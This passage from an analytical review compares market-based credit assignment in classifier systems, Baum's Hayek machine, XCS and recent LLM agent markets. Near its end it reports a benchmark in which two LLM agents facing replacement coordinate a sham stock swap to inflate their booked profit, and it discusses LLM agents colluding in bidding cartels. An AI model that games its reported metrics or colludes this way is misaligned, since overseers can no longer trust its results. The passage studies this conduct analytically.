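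In the worst case, a first-price auction still achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible welfare. Competition raises this guarantee. If at least two agents always value the task at a fraction α of the expected top value or more, the guarantee becomes

(1 − 1/e) + α/e.

For α = 0.5 this gives 82%, because competition keeps the winning bid at or above half the expected top value and the auction recovers at least 63% of the other half.

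Competition also has to be dependable. Suppose several agents reach 90% of the expected top value, but only on nine tasks out of ten. The guarantee stays at about 63% with two such agents but rises to 84% with 16.

Simulated results were much better than the guarantees. With 110 models bidding on over 30,000 prompts, welfare reached 99.2% of the maximum, and 98.8% in a search for an especially bad equilibrium. Sending every prompt to the best single model would have reached 78.1%.

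But each of these auctions sells a single prompt, and nobody resells the result, so the winner's margin still counts toward total welfare. In a chain, that margin reduces the previous agent's income. The study also compared four small markets of four models each. The last column below shows what would happen if the same shading occurred at ten successive links.

| Models in the market | Winner's shading | Welfare lost | Passed back over ten links |
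|---|---|---|---|
| Four similar generalists | 12.3% | 0.4% | 27% |
| Four generalists with different strengths | 19.8% | 1.2% | 11% |
| Two generalists, two weak models | 22.3% | 0.8% | 8% |
| One generalist, three weak models | 29.1% | 5.1% | 3% |

A market can therefore choose the right agent almost every time and still send very little money back to the start of a chain. Early agents with running costs may go bankrupt as a result. If acting cost nothing, the low income might not matter, because even a small amount would show which early actions were useful.

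More rivals would reduce the shading but could not eliminate it, because agents need some profit to enter the market. The platform could also enter its own model that always bids its true value. This would stop the price from collapsing at any link where the platform had a usable model, though it would not remove the margins either.

### How long were the tested chains?

The chains in Gemp and colleagues' language-model markets were too short to test any of this severely. The News Market took about three steps per question, and HotpotQA averaged 2.37 steps out of a maximum of six. If each link passes back 90% of the reward it receives, 73% still remains after three links.

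Xu and colleagues tested longer episodes, with up to 64 decisions for robot navigation and research questions, and more than 100 in Minecraft. A bid in their design is a share of later income, so bidding 0.8 at every turn passes back 11% of that income over ten turns. They trained the single model used for comparison with a discount of 0.95, which leaves 60% over the same ten turns.

On research questions, where the only reward comes at the end, bids of 0.8 would pass back about 1% of the reward over twenty turns, against 36% for the single model. The three bidding agents still answered more than twice as many questions correctly as it did. This may be partly because all the models first learned from demonstrations, so the early actions did not depend entirely on this credit. It may also be because only the actions learn from the bucket brigade. The bids learn from the total reward of replayed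 episodes, which resembles Grefenstette's whole-episode credit and does not shrink with distance.

In Minecraft, the agent also earns rewards along the way, such as 6 points for making a crafting table, so early actions can be rewarded before it gets the iron pickaxe.

When Xu and colleagues used random numbers instead of the learned bids to assign credit, the reward was about 31, against 42 with the learned bids. They conclude that the learned bids provide a better training signal. But the random numbers lay between 0 and 1 and averaged 0.5, so on average only 0.1% of the credit was passed back over ten turns. If the learned bids were usually higher than 0.5, some of the 11-point gap may come from credit reaching further back, whatever information the bids contained. A run with every share fixed at the average learned bid would help separate the two explanations.

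Long reach was not enough either. The agents that took turns in a fixed rotation trained with the 0.95 discount but still did worse than both.

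## Why could general rules and their exceptions not coexist?

Unlike the rules in a chain, which act one after another, a general rule and its exception in a default hierarchy compete for the same turn, and the exception has to win every time. Holland expected the auction to ensure this by itself.

Holland argued that the exception spares the default a loss each time the exception wins. He thought the same would hold for rules that influence the outcome only through other rules. This works only if the exception keeps outbidding the default for as long as both exist.

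### The exception's lead disappears

The earlier default rule, 1##, is wrong only for the message 111. Suppose the four messages it matches are equally common, a right response earns 100 and a wrong one earns nothing. On its own, the default is right 75% of the time. A rule's bid settles at its average income, which is 75 for the default and 100 for an exception that is always right about 111. The exception therefore outbids the default by 25.

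Once the exception handles 111, however, the default stops making mistakes. It now earns 100 every time it acts, so its bid also climbs to 100 and the exception no longer outbids it.

Holland's bonus for specificity only delays this. If the constant c is 0.3 and specificity is the fraction of filled positions, the default bids a tenth of its strength and the exception bids three tenths. An exception that starts with the default's strength of 750 bids 225 against the default's 75. But it earns only 100 per turn, so it loses strength until its bid falls to 100.

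| | Default's strength | Default's bid | Exception's strength | Exception's bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exception arrives | 750 | 75 | 750 | 225 |
| After 40 messages | 989 | 98.9 | 345 | 103.5 |
| Equilibrium | 1,000 | 100 | 333 | 100 |

At equilibrium, specificity affects how much strength a rule holds and has no effect on what it bids.

If payoffs were perfectly steady, the exception would keep outbidding the default, though by a shrinking margin. But returns vary, and bids vary with them. In one of Smith's examples, a rule sells its output for 20 half the time and bids 10. A single sale raises its next bid to 11, and a single failure cuts it to 9. Two rules whose bids both hover around 100 would keep overtaking each other. Whenever the default wins the message 111, it pays about 100, earns nothing, and its bid drops to about 90. The exception then leads again, but after 22 correct turns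 the default's bid is back within 1 of the exception's, and it could wrongly win 111 again.

The version of the auction that picks winners at random, with chances proportional to their bids, does worse. If the default bids d and the exception bids 100, the default wins 111 with probability d/(d + 100). The default's bid settles where it equals its average income:

d = 300 / (3 + d/(d + 100))

This simplifies to d² = 7,500, so d is about 87, and the default wins 46% of the turns it is certain to get wrong. The system is right 88% of the time, compared with 75% without the exception and 100% if the exception always won, so the exception provides only about half of the improvement it could.

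The exception also gains nothing from the default, since it earns 100 per turn whether or not the default exists. Smith therefore describes a default hierarchy as commensalism, a relationship in which one species gains and the other is unaffected. He adds that the default might even count as a parasite, because its greater strength reduces the exception's chance of being picked as a parent by the genetic algorithm. With strengths of 1,000 and 333, the default is three times as likely to be picked, and the exception is more likely to be replaced by another rule's offspring. Smith cites experiments on default hierarchies that Riolo published in 1987, alongside his work on long chains, as evidence that this instability damaged real systems.

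### Price and priority

In this design, a rule's bid both pays the previous rule for the value of its work and sets the bidder's priority. The default and the exception each earn 100 when they act, so as payments their bids should be the same. But the exception must bid more to take priority over the default, so a single number per rule can't serve both purposes.

In *Bid Competition and Specificity Reconsidered* (1988), Wilson reported experiments in which this bid competition did not improve performance or encourage default hierarchies. He also concluded that specificity should not affect how much strength a rule loses when it acts. Default hierarchies did form under a somewhat different algorithm. Wilson used a simplified classifier system and warned that the standard one might behave differently.

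The example suggests that the exception loses its lead because it pays extra for being specific. If every rule instead paid a tenth of its strength, and specificity counted only in choosing the winner, both rules would settle at a strength of 1,000. Multiplying by specificity would then give the exception a priority of 1,000 and the default 333, so the exception would keep its lead.

A permanent bonus for detail can favor bad rules. Suppose the genetic algorithm also produces a rule for the message 110 that is right 40% of the time. Its strength settles at 400, and its priority is also 400 because it has no # symbols. It therefore beats the default rule, which has a priority of 333, on a message that the default always gets right.

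Smith and Goldberg (1992), in *Reinforcement learning with classifier systems*, separated priority from strength more fully by giving each rule its own priority factor. A protected default can then grow as strong as its exception without taking priority over it.

Another way is to drop the auction and put the rules in a fixed order. Bacardit, Goldberg and Butz, in *Improving the Performance of a Pittsburgh Learning Classifier System*, evolved complete lists of rules with a default that applies only when no rule above it matches. They tested this on the 11-bit multiplexer, a standard problem in which three bits specify which of the other eight holds the answer. Without a default, a solution needs 16 rules, two for each of the eight positions. With "otherwise answer 0" at the bottom, it needs nine. The default hierarchy was therefore a sound idea that saved nearly as many rules as Holland had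 hoped, but bidding could not maintain one.

Most of the field abandoned default hierarchies. *XCS-DH* (2016) says this was because the credit assignment problems were so hard to solve, and that XCS, which breeds rules for accuracy, does not support such hierarchies.

### Wrong, but richer than the right rule

So far, every right answer has received the same reward. When rewards differ between situations, a general rule can beat its exception from the start, without any protection.

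Suppose a right answer earns 1,000 in one of two equally common situations and 100 in the other. A rule that gives the same answer in both is right in the first and wrong in the second, so it earns 500 on average and bids 500. A specific rule that is always right in the second situation earns only 100, so it bids 100 and loses every time. Tim Kovacs, who studied such general rules around 2000, called them strong overgenerals because they act in situations where they are wrong and are stronger than the correct rules they compete with. He also showed that whether they arise depends on the reward function. If a right answer earned 100 in both situations, the overgeneral rule would average 50 and lose to the specific one.

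A related distortion favours rules that act only when times are good. *Rule of Thumb and Dynamic Programming* (Lettau and Uhlig, 1995) compared what a classifier system learns with the solution from dynamic programming, which finds the best decision in each state by working backward from its consequences. It found that the two can differ even when the best decision rule is available to the system, because bad decisions in good times can "feel better" than good decisions in bad times.

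For example, a prudent rule might make the best decision in every situation, which is worth 100 in good times and 20 in bad. If the two are equally common, it bids the average, 60. A careless rule bids only in good times, when its decision is worth 80. It therefore wins in good times, and the system gets 80 instead of 100. The prudent rule now acts only in bad times, so its bid falls to 20, and the careless rule outbids it by 60 instead of 20.

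The outcome also depends on the rules' starting bids. If the careless rule's first bid had been below 60, it would never have won a turn, and the prudent rule would have kept control. Lettau and Uhlig likewise found that a classifier system can generally learn more than one outcome. They applied the result to the puzzle of why consumers respond more to temporary changes in income than standard theory predicts. A population of simple rules learning in this way would also respond more than the theory predicts.

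The prudent rule's income falls when a rival takes away its best situations, whereas the default's income rises when an exception takes away its worst ones. Each rule makes the same bid in every situation where it acts, and that bid depends on which situations its rivals have left to it.

### Why a high-priority rule goes broke

Someone writing the rules by hand might try to make the exception override the general rule by giving it a very high bid. But in an economy where rules pay one another, the exception usually can't afford that bid.

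A cleaning robot might have a default rule, "sweep", that bids 40, and an exception, "recharge", that applies when the battery is low. "Recharge" has to outbid "sweep" or the robot will stall in the middle of the floor, so the programmer sets its bid at 60. "Recharge" wins and pays 60, then "sweep" wins the next turn and pays "recharge" 40. The exception loses 20 each time it does its job. A bid of 41 would still lose 1, and with any bid below 40 the robot would go on sweeping, so no bid lets the exception win without a loss.

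In the robot's rules, a high bidder comes before a lower one, which breaks the stability condition that Baum and Durdanovic give for chains. They credit the point to Baum's 1996 paper and to independent work by Lettau and Uhlig in 1999. People who write programs in such a language naturally give high bids to the rules that should come first, which often puts a high bidder before a low one. Many such programs therefore stop working once the rules have to pay for their turns.

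This may limit what a classifier system can compute. Stephanie Forrest proved in 1985 that the language of classifier systems can express any computation, but Baum and Durdanovic point out that nobody knows whether the stable arrangements alone can. They blame the same condition for a weakness in Baum's first economy, which solved large Blocks World puzzles only when it received extra rewards for partial progress.

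The robot's problem goes away if "sweep" can adjust its bid to the battery level. Sweeping might be worth 40 with a full battery and only 5 with a nearly empty one. If "sweep" bids those amounts, "recharge" can bid anything between 5 and 40, win the turn and make a profit. The order of bids then matches the order of the work, because charging the battery moves the robot to a more valuable state.

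### When the newest agent goes first

Economy of Minds has a version of the same limitation because its bids are fixed. Each new agent enters with a bid just above those of its rivals, so later entrants take priority over earlier ones.

Suppose a turn is worth 5, 7 and 9 in three equally common situations, and a specialist in each bids that amount. A new generalist, just as competent in all three, first becomes eligible in the third. It enters at 9.1 and keeps that bid, so it outbids every specialist. Its turns are worth 7 on average, so it loses an average of 2.1 per turn. With a starting wealth of 20, it goes broke after about ten turns. Until then, the specialists pay rent and earn nothing.

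A specialist that arrives after the generalist has priority over it for the same reason. This can make a default hierarchy more stable than it was under Holland's rules. If a right answer earns 10, a default for the four messages might bid 7 and a later exception for 111 might bid 7.1. Once the exception handles 111, the default earns 10 per turn, but its bid stays at 7, so the exception still outbids it.

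Copying can bring back the old instability. A protected default makes a profit of 3 per turn and acts three times as often as its exception, so it is likely to become one of the rich agents that the program copies. If a copy first becomes eligible on the message 111, it enters with a bid of 7.2 and takes the exception's turn, leaving the exception with no income. The copy gets 111 wrong every time but is right on the other three messages, so it earns 7.5 on average and still gains 0.3 per turn.

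Further entrants should eventually correct this. Once bids pass 7.5, a generalist that displaces the exception loses money and goes bankrupt, while a new exception can bid up to 10. But every new copy of the default can take over 111 again until its wealth runs out. In Holland's systems, one rule's bid rose until it caught up with its exception, whereas here successive descendants of the default would do the catching up. This follows from Qi and colleagues' entry rule, but they did not test this case.

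Bids that depend on the situation largely avoid the problem. In Hayek3, the later economy that Baum and Durdanovic built, each agent simulates its own program on the current puzzle and bids the number it returns, unless that number exceeds the agent's wealth. A general agent can therefore bid high on puzzles where its moves help and low on others. The bidding networks in Gemp and colleagues' market and the language models in Xu and colleagues' design can do the same.

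Agents can vary their bids by situation only as far as they can tell situations apart. Gemp and colleagues' networks receive little input besides the assessor's score for each agent. If the assessor gives a general agent an 8 both where it is right and where it is wrong, the agent's network has to offer about the same amount in both cases, and its bid becomes an average again. A carelessly assigned score can hide as much as the # symbols in a classifier's condition, which hid the difference between 110 and 111.

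### The generalist that did not take over

Qi and colleagues tested whether one broadly capable agent would drive out the specialists. Their finance economy consisted of agents with one tool each, and they added a generalist that could search company filings, search the web, read web pages and query stored documents.

The generalist multiplied briefly around the eleventh and twelfth of the 30 training questions, then shrank back to a single agent and stayed there. The agents that searched filings and those that searched the web kept multiplying, reaching roughly five to eight late in training.

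Qi and colleagues attribute this to how the prompts evolved. Each revision of the generalist's prompt added another broad caution: split the question into parts, cover every year, trace each figure to its source, check that the result is plausible. The filings agent's prompt became more exact about mistakes in that agent's work, such as using the wrong fiscal period or reporting one segment's figure when the question called for the company's total. On their account, the specialist was better at each turn, and the market rewarded it.

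That may be right, but the entry rule alone would produce a similar curve. New copies of a generalist enter with high bids, win a series of turns in situations worth less than they pay, and disappear. The number of agents cannot distinguish the two explanations. It is also a poor measure of control, because one surviving generalist with a high bid could win a large share of the turns. But Qi and colleagues report that the specialists often won auctions, so the generalist had no monopoly.

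The result is reassuring about monopoly, but less so about default hierarchies. This generalist was competent at all four kinds of work, whereas Holland's default rule is reliably wrong in certain cases, and the system depends on an exception rule to stop it there. The result doesn't show whether an agent market can keep an exception agent in business, especially if those cases are rare.

### The agent that is rarely needed

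Suppose a checker pays rent of 1 per task and acts only on a fault that turns up once in 500 tasks. To break even, it must earn 500 plus its bid each time it acts. That income comes from the next agent's bid, but if a task pays 10, no solvent agent would keep bidding anything near 500. Even if it bid nothing, the checker would need to act on at least one task in ten to cover its rent.

The checker would probably go bankrupt before the fault first appeared. Its starting wealth of 20 lasts 20 tasks, and the chance that the fault appears in that time is about 4%.

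The fault might be serious enough to justify the cost. If it caused 5,000 in damage, a checker that prevented it would save an average of 10 per task for a rent of 1. But the economy pays out only what the grader awards. Unless the grader subtracts the 5,000 when the fault gets through, agents lose nothing by ignoring it and have no reason to pay for the check.

Classifier systems had the same weakness. Under a tax of 1% per time step, a rule that goes unused for 500 steps keeps less than 1% of its strength. The exception for 111 would fall from a strength of 333 to about 2. When its message arrived, it would bid less than 1 against the default's bid of nearly 100.

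The published experiments in Economy of Minds show only mild signs of this. On the maths problems, charging ten times the normal rent lowered the mean score from 43.9% to 41.8% and the best run from 57.0% to 47.0%. In the scientific research economy, a verifier acted in three of the ten successful episodes that Qi and colleagues list. They note that in one later episode a separate verifier had become less useful because the executor's prompt had taken over many of its checks. This is a sensible way to handle common faults, but an LLM that rewrites prompts after failures can't add a check for a rare fault until the fault has appeared and somebody has noticed it.

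Because rent is the main cause, a specialist that rarely acts should fare better in the other two designs. Xu and colleagues' agents have no wealth to lose. In Gemp and colleagues' market, the costs come from running the model, so an agent that doesn't act spends little. The specialist's bidding network there would still be slow to learn what its turn is worth, because it would have only about two cases to learn from in one pass through 1,000 tasks.

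Ordinary test scores would hardly reveal the loss of such an agent. The finance test had 20 questions, and if one question in 500 needed the checker, there would be a 96% chance that none of the 20 did. A population that had bankrupted its checker would then score the same as one that had kept it, or slightly better if the checker sometimes took a turn when it wasn't needed.

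## Which repairs worked, and what did they give up?

Eric Baum and Stewart Wilson diagnosed the same failures differently. Baum thought the economy had poorly defined property rights, because rules could earn money from a payoff that no rule clearly owned, so he kept the market and changed its laws. Wilson thought wealth was the wrong measure of a rule's fitness, so he kept the rules but gave up most of the market.

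### Baum's property law

Baum named his design the Hayek machine, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices can coordinate people who each have only a small part of the relevant knowledge. The machine follows three principles: everything has an owner, every trade is voluntary, and whatever one agent pays, another receives.

The Hayek machine gives everything an owner by auctioning the whole world to one agent at a time. The winner alone can act on the puzzle, collect any reward and sell the puzzle on, so an agent can no longer profit just by being active when the payoff arrives. Trade is voluntary because an owner can refuse to sell by outbidding the others in the next auction. Refusing costs nothing, since the owner pays its bid to itself.

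Baum and Durdanovic list the bids from one game of Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid to let one out.

| Turn | Agent | Pays | Receives | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1052 | 6.75 | 7.37 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 1011 | 7.37 | 9.21 | 1.84 |
| 3 | 1006 | 9.21 | 13.74 | 4.53 |
| 4 | 1198 | 13.74 | 13.85, from itself | 0.11 |
| 5 | 1198 | 13.85 | 13.00, the payoff | −0.85 |

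Agent 1198 kept the puzzle for a second turn by outbidding everyone else, but it paid slightly more than the payoff and made up the loss on other puzzles. The five gains add up to 6.25, which is the payoff of 13 minus the first bid of 6.75, because the first bid goes to the world and the payments in between cancel out.

Baum and Durdanovic argue that under these rules a new agent can make money only by increasing what the world pays out. It can't take money from the others unless they accept losing trades, and agents that keep accepting them go broke. But the argument holds only if bids are already close to value. If an incumbent pays 5 for a turn worth 10, an equally good newcomer can bid 6 and earn 4 without improving anything.

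Creating a new agent also conserves money. An agent can create a mutated copy of itself once its wealth exceeds ten times the standard starting capital. It gives the child that capital from its own wealth and later collects a tenth of the child's profits, plus a small constant sum. With a starting capital of 100, a parent that has 1,050 drops to 950 and must earn more before it can create another child. If the child's wealth falls below its starting capital, the program removes the child and returns its remaining wealth to the parent, so the parent bears the loss.

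The program sets the starting capital to the largest reward the economy has ever earned. This is zero at first, and a hand-written agent called Seed produces random programs until one of its descendants earns something.

Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber's *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* (2001) traces the older idea of conserving money to a design that Schmidhuber published in 1987. Agents in that design could still take money from one another and use it in ways that did nothing for the system, so conservation alone did not protect property. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) gives the same history, in which Schmidhuber added conservation to Holland's scheme and Baum added strict ownership.

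### Two hundred blocks

The main test was Blocks World. One stack of coloured blocks serves as a model, and three other stacks contain the same colours in random order. The program has to move blocks one at a time until one of the three matches the model, then declare that it has finished. It earns n for correctly copying a stack of n blocks, and nothing if the copy is wrong or it runs out of moves.

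After a few hundred thousand practice puzzles, the economy solved nearly all puzzles with 100-block stacks. The best run also solved almost 90% of those with 200 blocks in three colours. Hundreds of agents acted in sequence, each making tens of moves, and the only reward came at the end. In contrast, Wilson and Goldberg's 1989 review had found that classifier systems rarely sustained chains of more than a few rules.

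The agents fell into three types. "Cleaners" removed wrong blocks from the copy, about a thousand "stackers" moved blocks around and added some to the copy, and "closers" declared the puzzle finished. A stacker's bid rose with the number of correct blocks its moves would leave in place. So in each auction, hundreds of stackers each simulated a different set of moves, and the one whose moves would make the most progress won.

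Other learning methods did far worse. A neural network trained to estimate the value of each position solved puzzles of up to 8 blocks. Genetic programming, which evolves a single complete program, used the same language as the Hayek machine and solved at best 80% of four-block puzzles. The experimenters made the task easier for both methods by telling the program when it had finished. A conventional planning program had solved a related 100-block puzzle, in which all the blocks started loose on the table, in 11 minutes. It had to search afresh for every puzzle, whereas the trained Hayek machine took a few seconds.

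These results depended on an instruction, written by hand by Baum and Durdanovic, that counts how many blocks of the copy are already correct. Without it, the neural network reached only 4 blocks, while the economy managed about 50 by evolving an approximate substitute. With a change to the language that made evolution easier, the economy rediscovered the exact count, but it then ran about 100 times more slowly and after a week could consistently solve puzzles of only 20 blocks.

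On Rubik's cube, the economy learned to place about 10 of the 20 movable pieces of a fully scrambled cube and then stopped improving. Further progress requires long sequences of turns that leave the finished pieces in place, and short mutations rarely produce such sequences. In Rush Hour, it solved 15 of the 40 puzzles in at least one run, and nine at once in its best run. Genetic programming solved none of the full puzzles.

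### Breaking the laws on purpose

Baum and Durdanovic also ran the economy while violating its principles. Besides the fast leaks already mentioned, free money from bugs or from newcomers funded from outside the economy ended cooperation on the puzzles.

One experiment deliberately broke property rights by choosing each winner at random, with probability proportional to its bid, as Wilson's ZCS does. The economy never got past six blocks, even with the counting instruction, and made no progress on Rubik's cube.

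A random draw weighted by bid violates an owner's rights. Suppose the owner values the puzzle at 50 and bids 50, while nine others bid 10 each. The owner loses the puzzle 64% of the time and receives only 10 for it.

But random choice could ruin the results simply because a closer that wins too early ends the puzzle with no reward. If closers made 1% of the bids at every auction, the chance of getting through 100 auctions without an early finish would be about 37%. Random choice also discards most of the stackers' search, because the best of a thousand similar bids wins only about one time in a thousand. This control therefore shows that the highest bidder has to win, but it is weaker evidence of why.

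A more direct test of Baum's diagnosis would let several agents act at once and share the payoff, with everything else unchanged. The published controls don't include such a test. The case against shared ownership rests on the argument about the commons and on the contrast with classifier systems, which differed from the Hayek machine in other ways. A Hayek agent could make dozens of moves in one turn and calculate its bid from the state of the puzzle. Either ability could have made long solutions easier to learn.

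### A difficult replication

Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber rebuilt Hayek4, a later version of Hayek whose agents are rules for rewriting text. Baum and Durdanovic had reported that Hayek4 found five rules that together solve Blocks World puzzles of any size. The rebuilt economy reached stacks of 30 blocks within 1,000 puzzles when Kwee and colleagues put those five rules in by hand, but it typically got stuck at stacks of 5 when it had to find the rules itself.

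They concluded that making the system stable "still seems to remain an art", whereas Baum and Durdanovic had found their own system largely insensitive to its settings. But the replication changed the original design. It paid a fixed reward of 100 regardless of the puzzle's size, allowed only one rule per agent, and adjusted bids with a standard reinforcement-learning method. Any of these changes might explain why the results differed.

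New agents caused problems even when the economy already had a complete solution. After Kwee and colleagues let the five working agents have children, progress slowed sharply, probably because each child entered with a bid slightly above the existing bids and always won. Economy of Minds uses the same entry rule. Baum and Durdanovic also saw new agents cause frequent failures, and calculated their scores only from puzzles in which no new agent had appeared.

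The price mechanism worked in a small maze. Two positions looked identical but required opposite moves, so the agents had to use a single bit of memory to record which side they had come from. The population grew to 1,000 or more agents, then shrank after about 1,000 attempts to eight that solved the maze. Every bid settled at 100, the same as the reward.

Their wealth, however, ranged from about 104 to 951. The agent with 104 made the last move to the food on every route, so the others could not have succeeded without it. A program that bred from the richest agents would have favoured the agent with 951 over it, although both were essential. Wilson's objection to wealth applies even in this market, which has good property law and accurate prices.

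### Wilson's measure of fitness

Wilson's XCS, published in 1995, replaces a rule's strength with three numbers: a predicted payoff, the typical error of that prediction, and a fitness that depends on the error. The system favours actions with high predicted payoffs, but breeds new rules from those with high fitness. A rule that correctly predicts a small payoff can therefore have many offspring.

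After each step, the program moves the rule's prediction a little way toward

target = reward + γ × (highest payoff predicted at the next step)

where γ is a discount, often 0.71. If the last move earns 1,000, a rule one step earlier learns to predict 710. Value moves back one step at a time, as in the bucket brigade, but no rule pays for it. The later rule keeps its prediction of 1,000. Rules have no money to lose or inflate, so conservation no longer matters.

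A rule counts as fully accurate if its average error is below a small tolerance. Above that tolerance, its accuracy falls steeply. A rule's fitness depends on its accuracy relative to that of the rules that act alongside it.

This solves the problem of strong overgeneral rules. In the earlier example, the general rule predicts its average of 500 and is wrong by 500 every time. The specific rule predicts 100 and gets 100, so XCS breeds from it.

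XCS also breeds only from rules active in the same situation, an idea Bull traces to Lashon Booker's GOFER system of 1982. In the corridor that defeated ZCS, a rule at the far end would compete to reproduce only with other rules for the same cell, and no longer with rules beside the food. General rules still have an advantage over equally accurate specific ones, because they are active more often and so have more chances to reproduce.

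XCS was partly a return to CS-1, which had also judged rules by their predictions. Bull reports that XCS solved several well-known test problems optimally and was put to practical use, especially in data mining. Researchers also gained a better mathematical understanding of these systems.

### What accuracy left out

XCS gave up default hierarchies, among other things. The default rule 1## is right for three of its four messages, so it predicts a reward of 75 when right answers earn 100 and wrong ones earn nothing. Its average error is 37.5, so XCS treats it as a bad rule. Without it, XCS needs three rules to get the right answers (10#, 1#0 and 111) instead of two, the default and its exception.

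XCS also keeps rules for the wrong answers, because a rule that always predicts a reward of zero and always receives zero is perfectly accurate. This brings the total to six rules. On the 11-bit multiplexer, a complete set for XCS has 32 rules, compared with nine for a list with a default rule.

XCS has no message list either, so rules cannot trigger one another or form a bridge like "going home". It is better at learning what to do in each situation, but does much less to pursue Holland's larger aim of rules that build plans together.

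Judging rules by accuracy works less well when payoffs are noisy. If the best possible action earns 100 half the time and nothing otherwise, even a rule that correctly predicts the average payoff of 50 is off by 50 on every turn. This makes it hard to tell whether a rule's errors come from chance or from covering too many situations. Bull cites experiments in which ZCS, which still bred rules by strength, beat XCS on some kinds of noisy task.

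XCS can also rate a flawed rule as accurate when the reward is distant. Suppose a rule acts in two maze cells, each 14 steps from a reward of 1,000, and its move is right in one and wasted in the other. With a discount factor of 0.71, the rule receives a payoff of about 12 in the first cell and 8 in the second. If the error tolerance is 10, this difference is too small to matter, and XCS counts the rule as fully accurate.

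ZCS shares payments among rules, picks winners at random and breeds new rules from the strongest ones, yet Bull reports that it can perform optimally on several standard tests if its settings are right. So neither bad property law nor wealth-based breeding caused failure on every task. They seem to have done the most harm when solutions were long or rewards were uneven.

### Does the money still add up?

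The new agent markets mostly follow Baum's repair, since they sell each turn to a single owner. They also inherit its main drawback, which is that agents can't work in parallel as Holland's rules could. Gemp and colleagues acknowledge that their market cannot run two steps at once, even when neither depends on the other.

To check whether such a market conserves money, one has to look at sales and at births.

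| Design | Does the seller receive what the buyer pays? | New money, apart from payoffs | Money that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayek machine | Yes | None, since parents fund children | First bid, computing tax |
| First-price auctions | Yes | None from sales | Running costs |
| Subsidised second-price auctions | No, the seller can receive more | The platform's subsidy | Running costs |
| Economy of Minds | Yes | Starting wealth of new agents | First bid, rent |

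First-price auctions pass the test for sales by design. The subsidised second-price auction fails it badly. In the translation market, the platform paid a $0.88 subsidy for a single sale, nearly as much as the $1 that the whole job earned.

Economy of Minds conserves money in sales but not when new agents are created. Qi and colleagues give every new agent a fixed starting wealth, and their published training procedure has no step that deducts it from a parent, so the program creates the money. Creating money this way is one of the violations that destroyed cooperation in Baum's economy.

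The starting wealth given to new agents could add more money than payoffs do. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks in a run, solve half of them and earn 10 for each success. Payoffs add 500. If the program also creates 50 agents with a starting wealth of 20 each, it adds another 1,000.

Much of that money would go to whoever sold turns to the newcomers. The earlier generalist that bid 9.1 for turns worth 7, for example, would lose all its starting wealth this way. In the Hayek machine, that generalist would disappear after its first losing task, and its parent would bear the loss. This rule is harsh on agents with variable results. A good newcomer that bids 4 and receives 10 half the time would have a 50% chance of being removed on its first turn.

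Free starting wealth can also support a family of agents that loses money. Qi and colleagues prove that a colluding group goes bankrupt if it keeps losing money to outsiders. But the proof includes only rewards and payments that cross the group's boundary, not the starting wealth of new members. If a group receives 20 with each birth and loses 15 to outsiders between births, it can survive indefinitely.

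Even so, the published experiments show no collapse like Baum's. On the maths problems, quadrupling the reward lowered the mean score from 43.9% to 40.9%, and cutting the reward to a fifth lowered the score to 39.0%. One likely reason is that bids in Economy of Minds are fixed, so extra wealth keeps an agent alive longer but never raises its bid. But the program still copies its richest agents, and some may be rich only because failing newcomers overpaid them.

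Making parents fund their offspring, as Baum did, would not work for every new agent. Many are corrected versions of bankrupt agents, which have no money left to give, and removing these newcomers halved the score on the finance questions. The house could fund them instead, since it already collects rent and the first bid of every task. If first bids averaged 5, four tasks would cover one newcomer's starting wealth of 20.

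## What can LLM bidders do that simple rules could not?

LLM agents can read the rules of a market, plan around them, talk to one another and lie. A rule in a classifier system contained no information about the other rules, and it could free-ride only if its string happened to match at the right moment. The failures described so far did not require scheming, so they can recur with any kind of bidder, but Holland's experience offers little guidance about bidders that can scheme.

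*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori et al., 2026) had six LLM agents run a simulated coffee supply chain of two farmers, two roasters and two retailers. In one test, both roasters ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and each had to report $8,000 of net income within 30 days or be replaced. On day 4, one roaster wrote to the other that the score counted a sale on delivery, while purchased stock remained an asset until it was sold, used or written down. It proposed that each sell the other a kilogram of cheap stock for $12,000. They made the swap on day 7 with green coffee that had cost about $7, and each booked a profit of almost $12,000.

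This agent worked out the loophole from the accounting rules and then recruited a partner by explaining it. Blind search can also find a loophole by chance, as one of EURISKO's heuristics did.

The three agent markets of 2026 give their models less opportunity to manipulate the market. Only Xu and colleagues let the LLMs write their own bids, and they train the bidding on the whole team's reward. In all three markets, though, an LLM writes the text that later agents read.

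### Can bankruptcy break up a cartel?

To find out when bankruptcy works against a group that coordinates its bids and prompts, Qi and colleagues add up the wealth of all its members. A payment from one member to another leaves the total unchanged. Leaving rent aside,

change in the group's wealth = rewards its members earn + payments from outsiders − payments to outsiders − first bids paid to the house.

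Suppose a verifier and an answering agent work together. The verifier pays an outsider 6 for its turn, and the answering agent buys the next turn from the verifier and earns a payoff of 10. Together they gain 4, whatever the answering agent pays the verifier. If that price is 8, each gains 2. If it is 50, the verifier gains 44 and the answering agent loses 40. The answering agent would soon go bankrupt. The program might then copy the verifier as one of its richest agents, even though the pair still gained only 4.

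Qi and colleagues prove that bankruptcy eventually removes every member of a group if the group, and every smaller group that could survive from it, loses money on average. The smaller groups matter because one member's bankruptcy can help the rest. For example, three agents might lose 3 per task together, while two of them would gain 2 per task without the third. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that a cartel that breaks even or better may persist and even become a monopoly. They did not test their result with colluding agents.

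Buyers can easily profit by forming a cartel. Suppose a turn is worth 10 to each of two answering agents and to nobody else. Competition would push the price toward 10. If one agent agrees to stay out, the other can bid 1 and keep 9, and they can swap roles on the next task so that both can pay their rent. The agent that sold the turn receives only 1. If it paid 3 for its own turn, it loses 2 each time, so a useful supplier goes bankrupt while the cartel survives. A cartel makes any number of buyers act as one, and the translation market collapsed in the same way when a link had only one buyer.

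The roasters would have gained nothing from their swap under Qi and colleagues' accounting, because the two $12,000 payments cancel. The swap worked because the simulation booked each sale as profit and each purchase as an asset.

### Do LLM agents collude?

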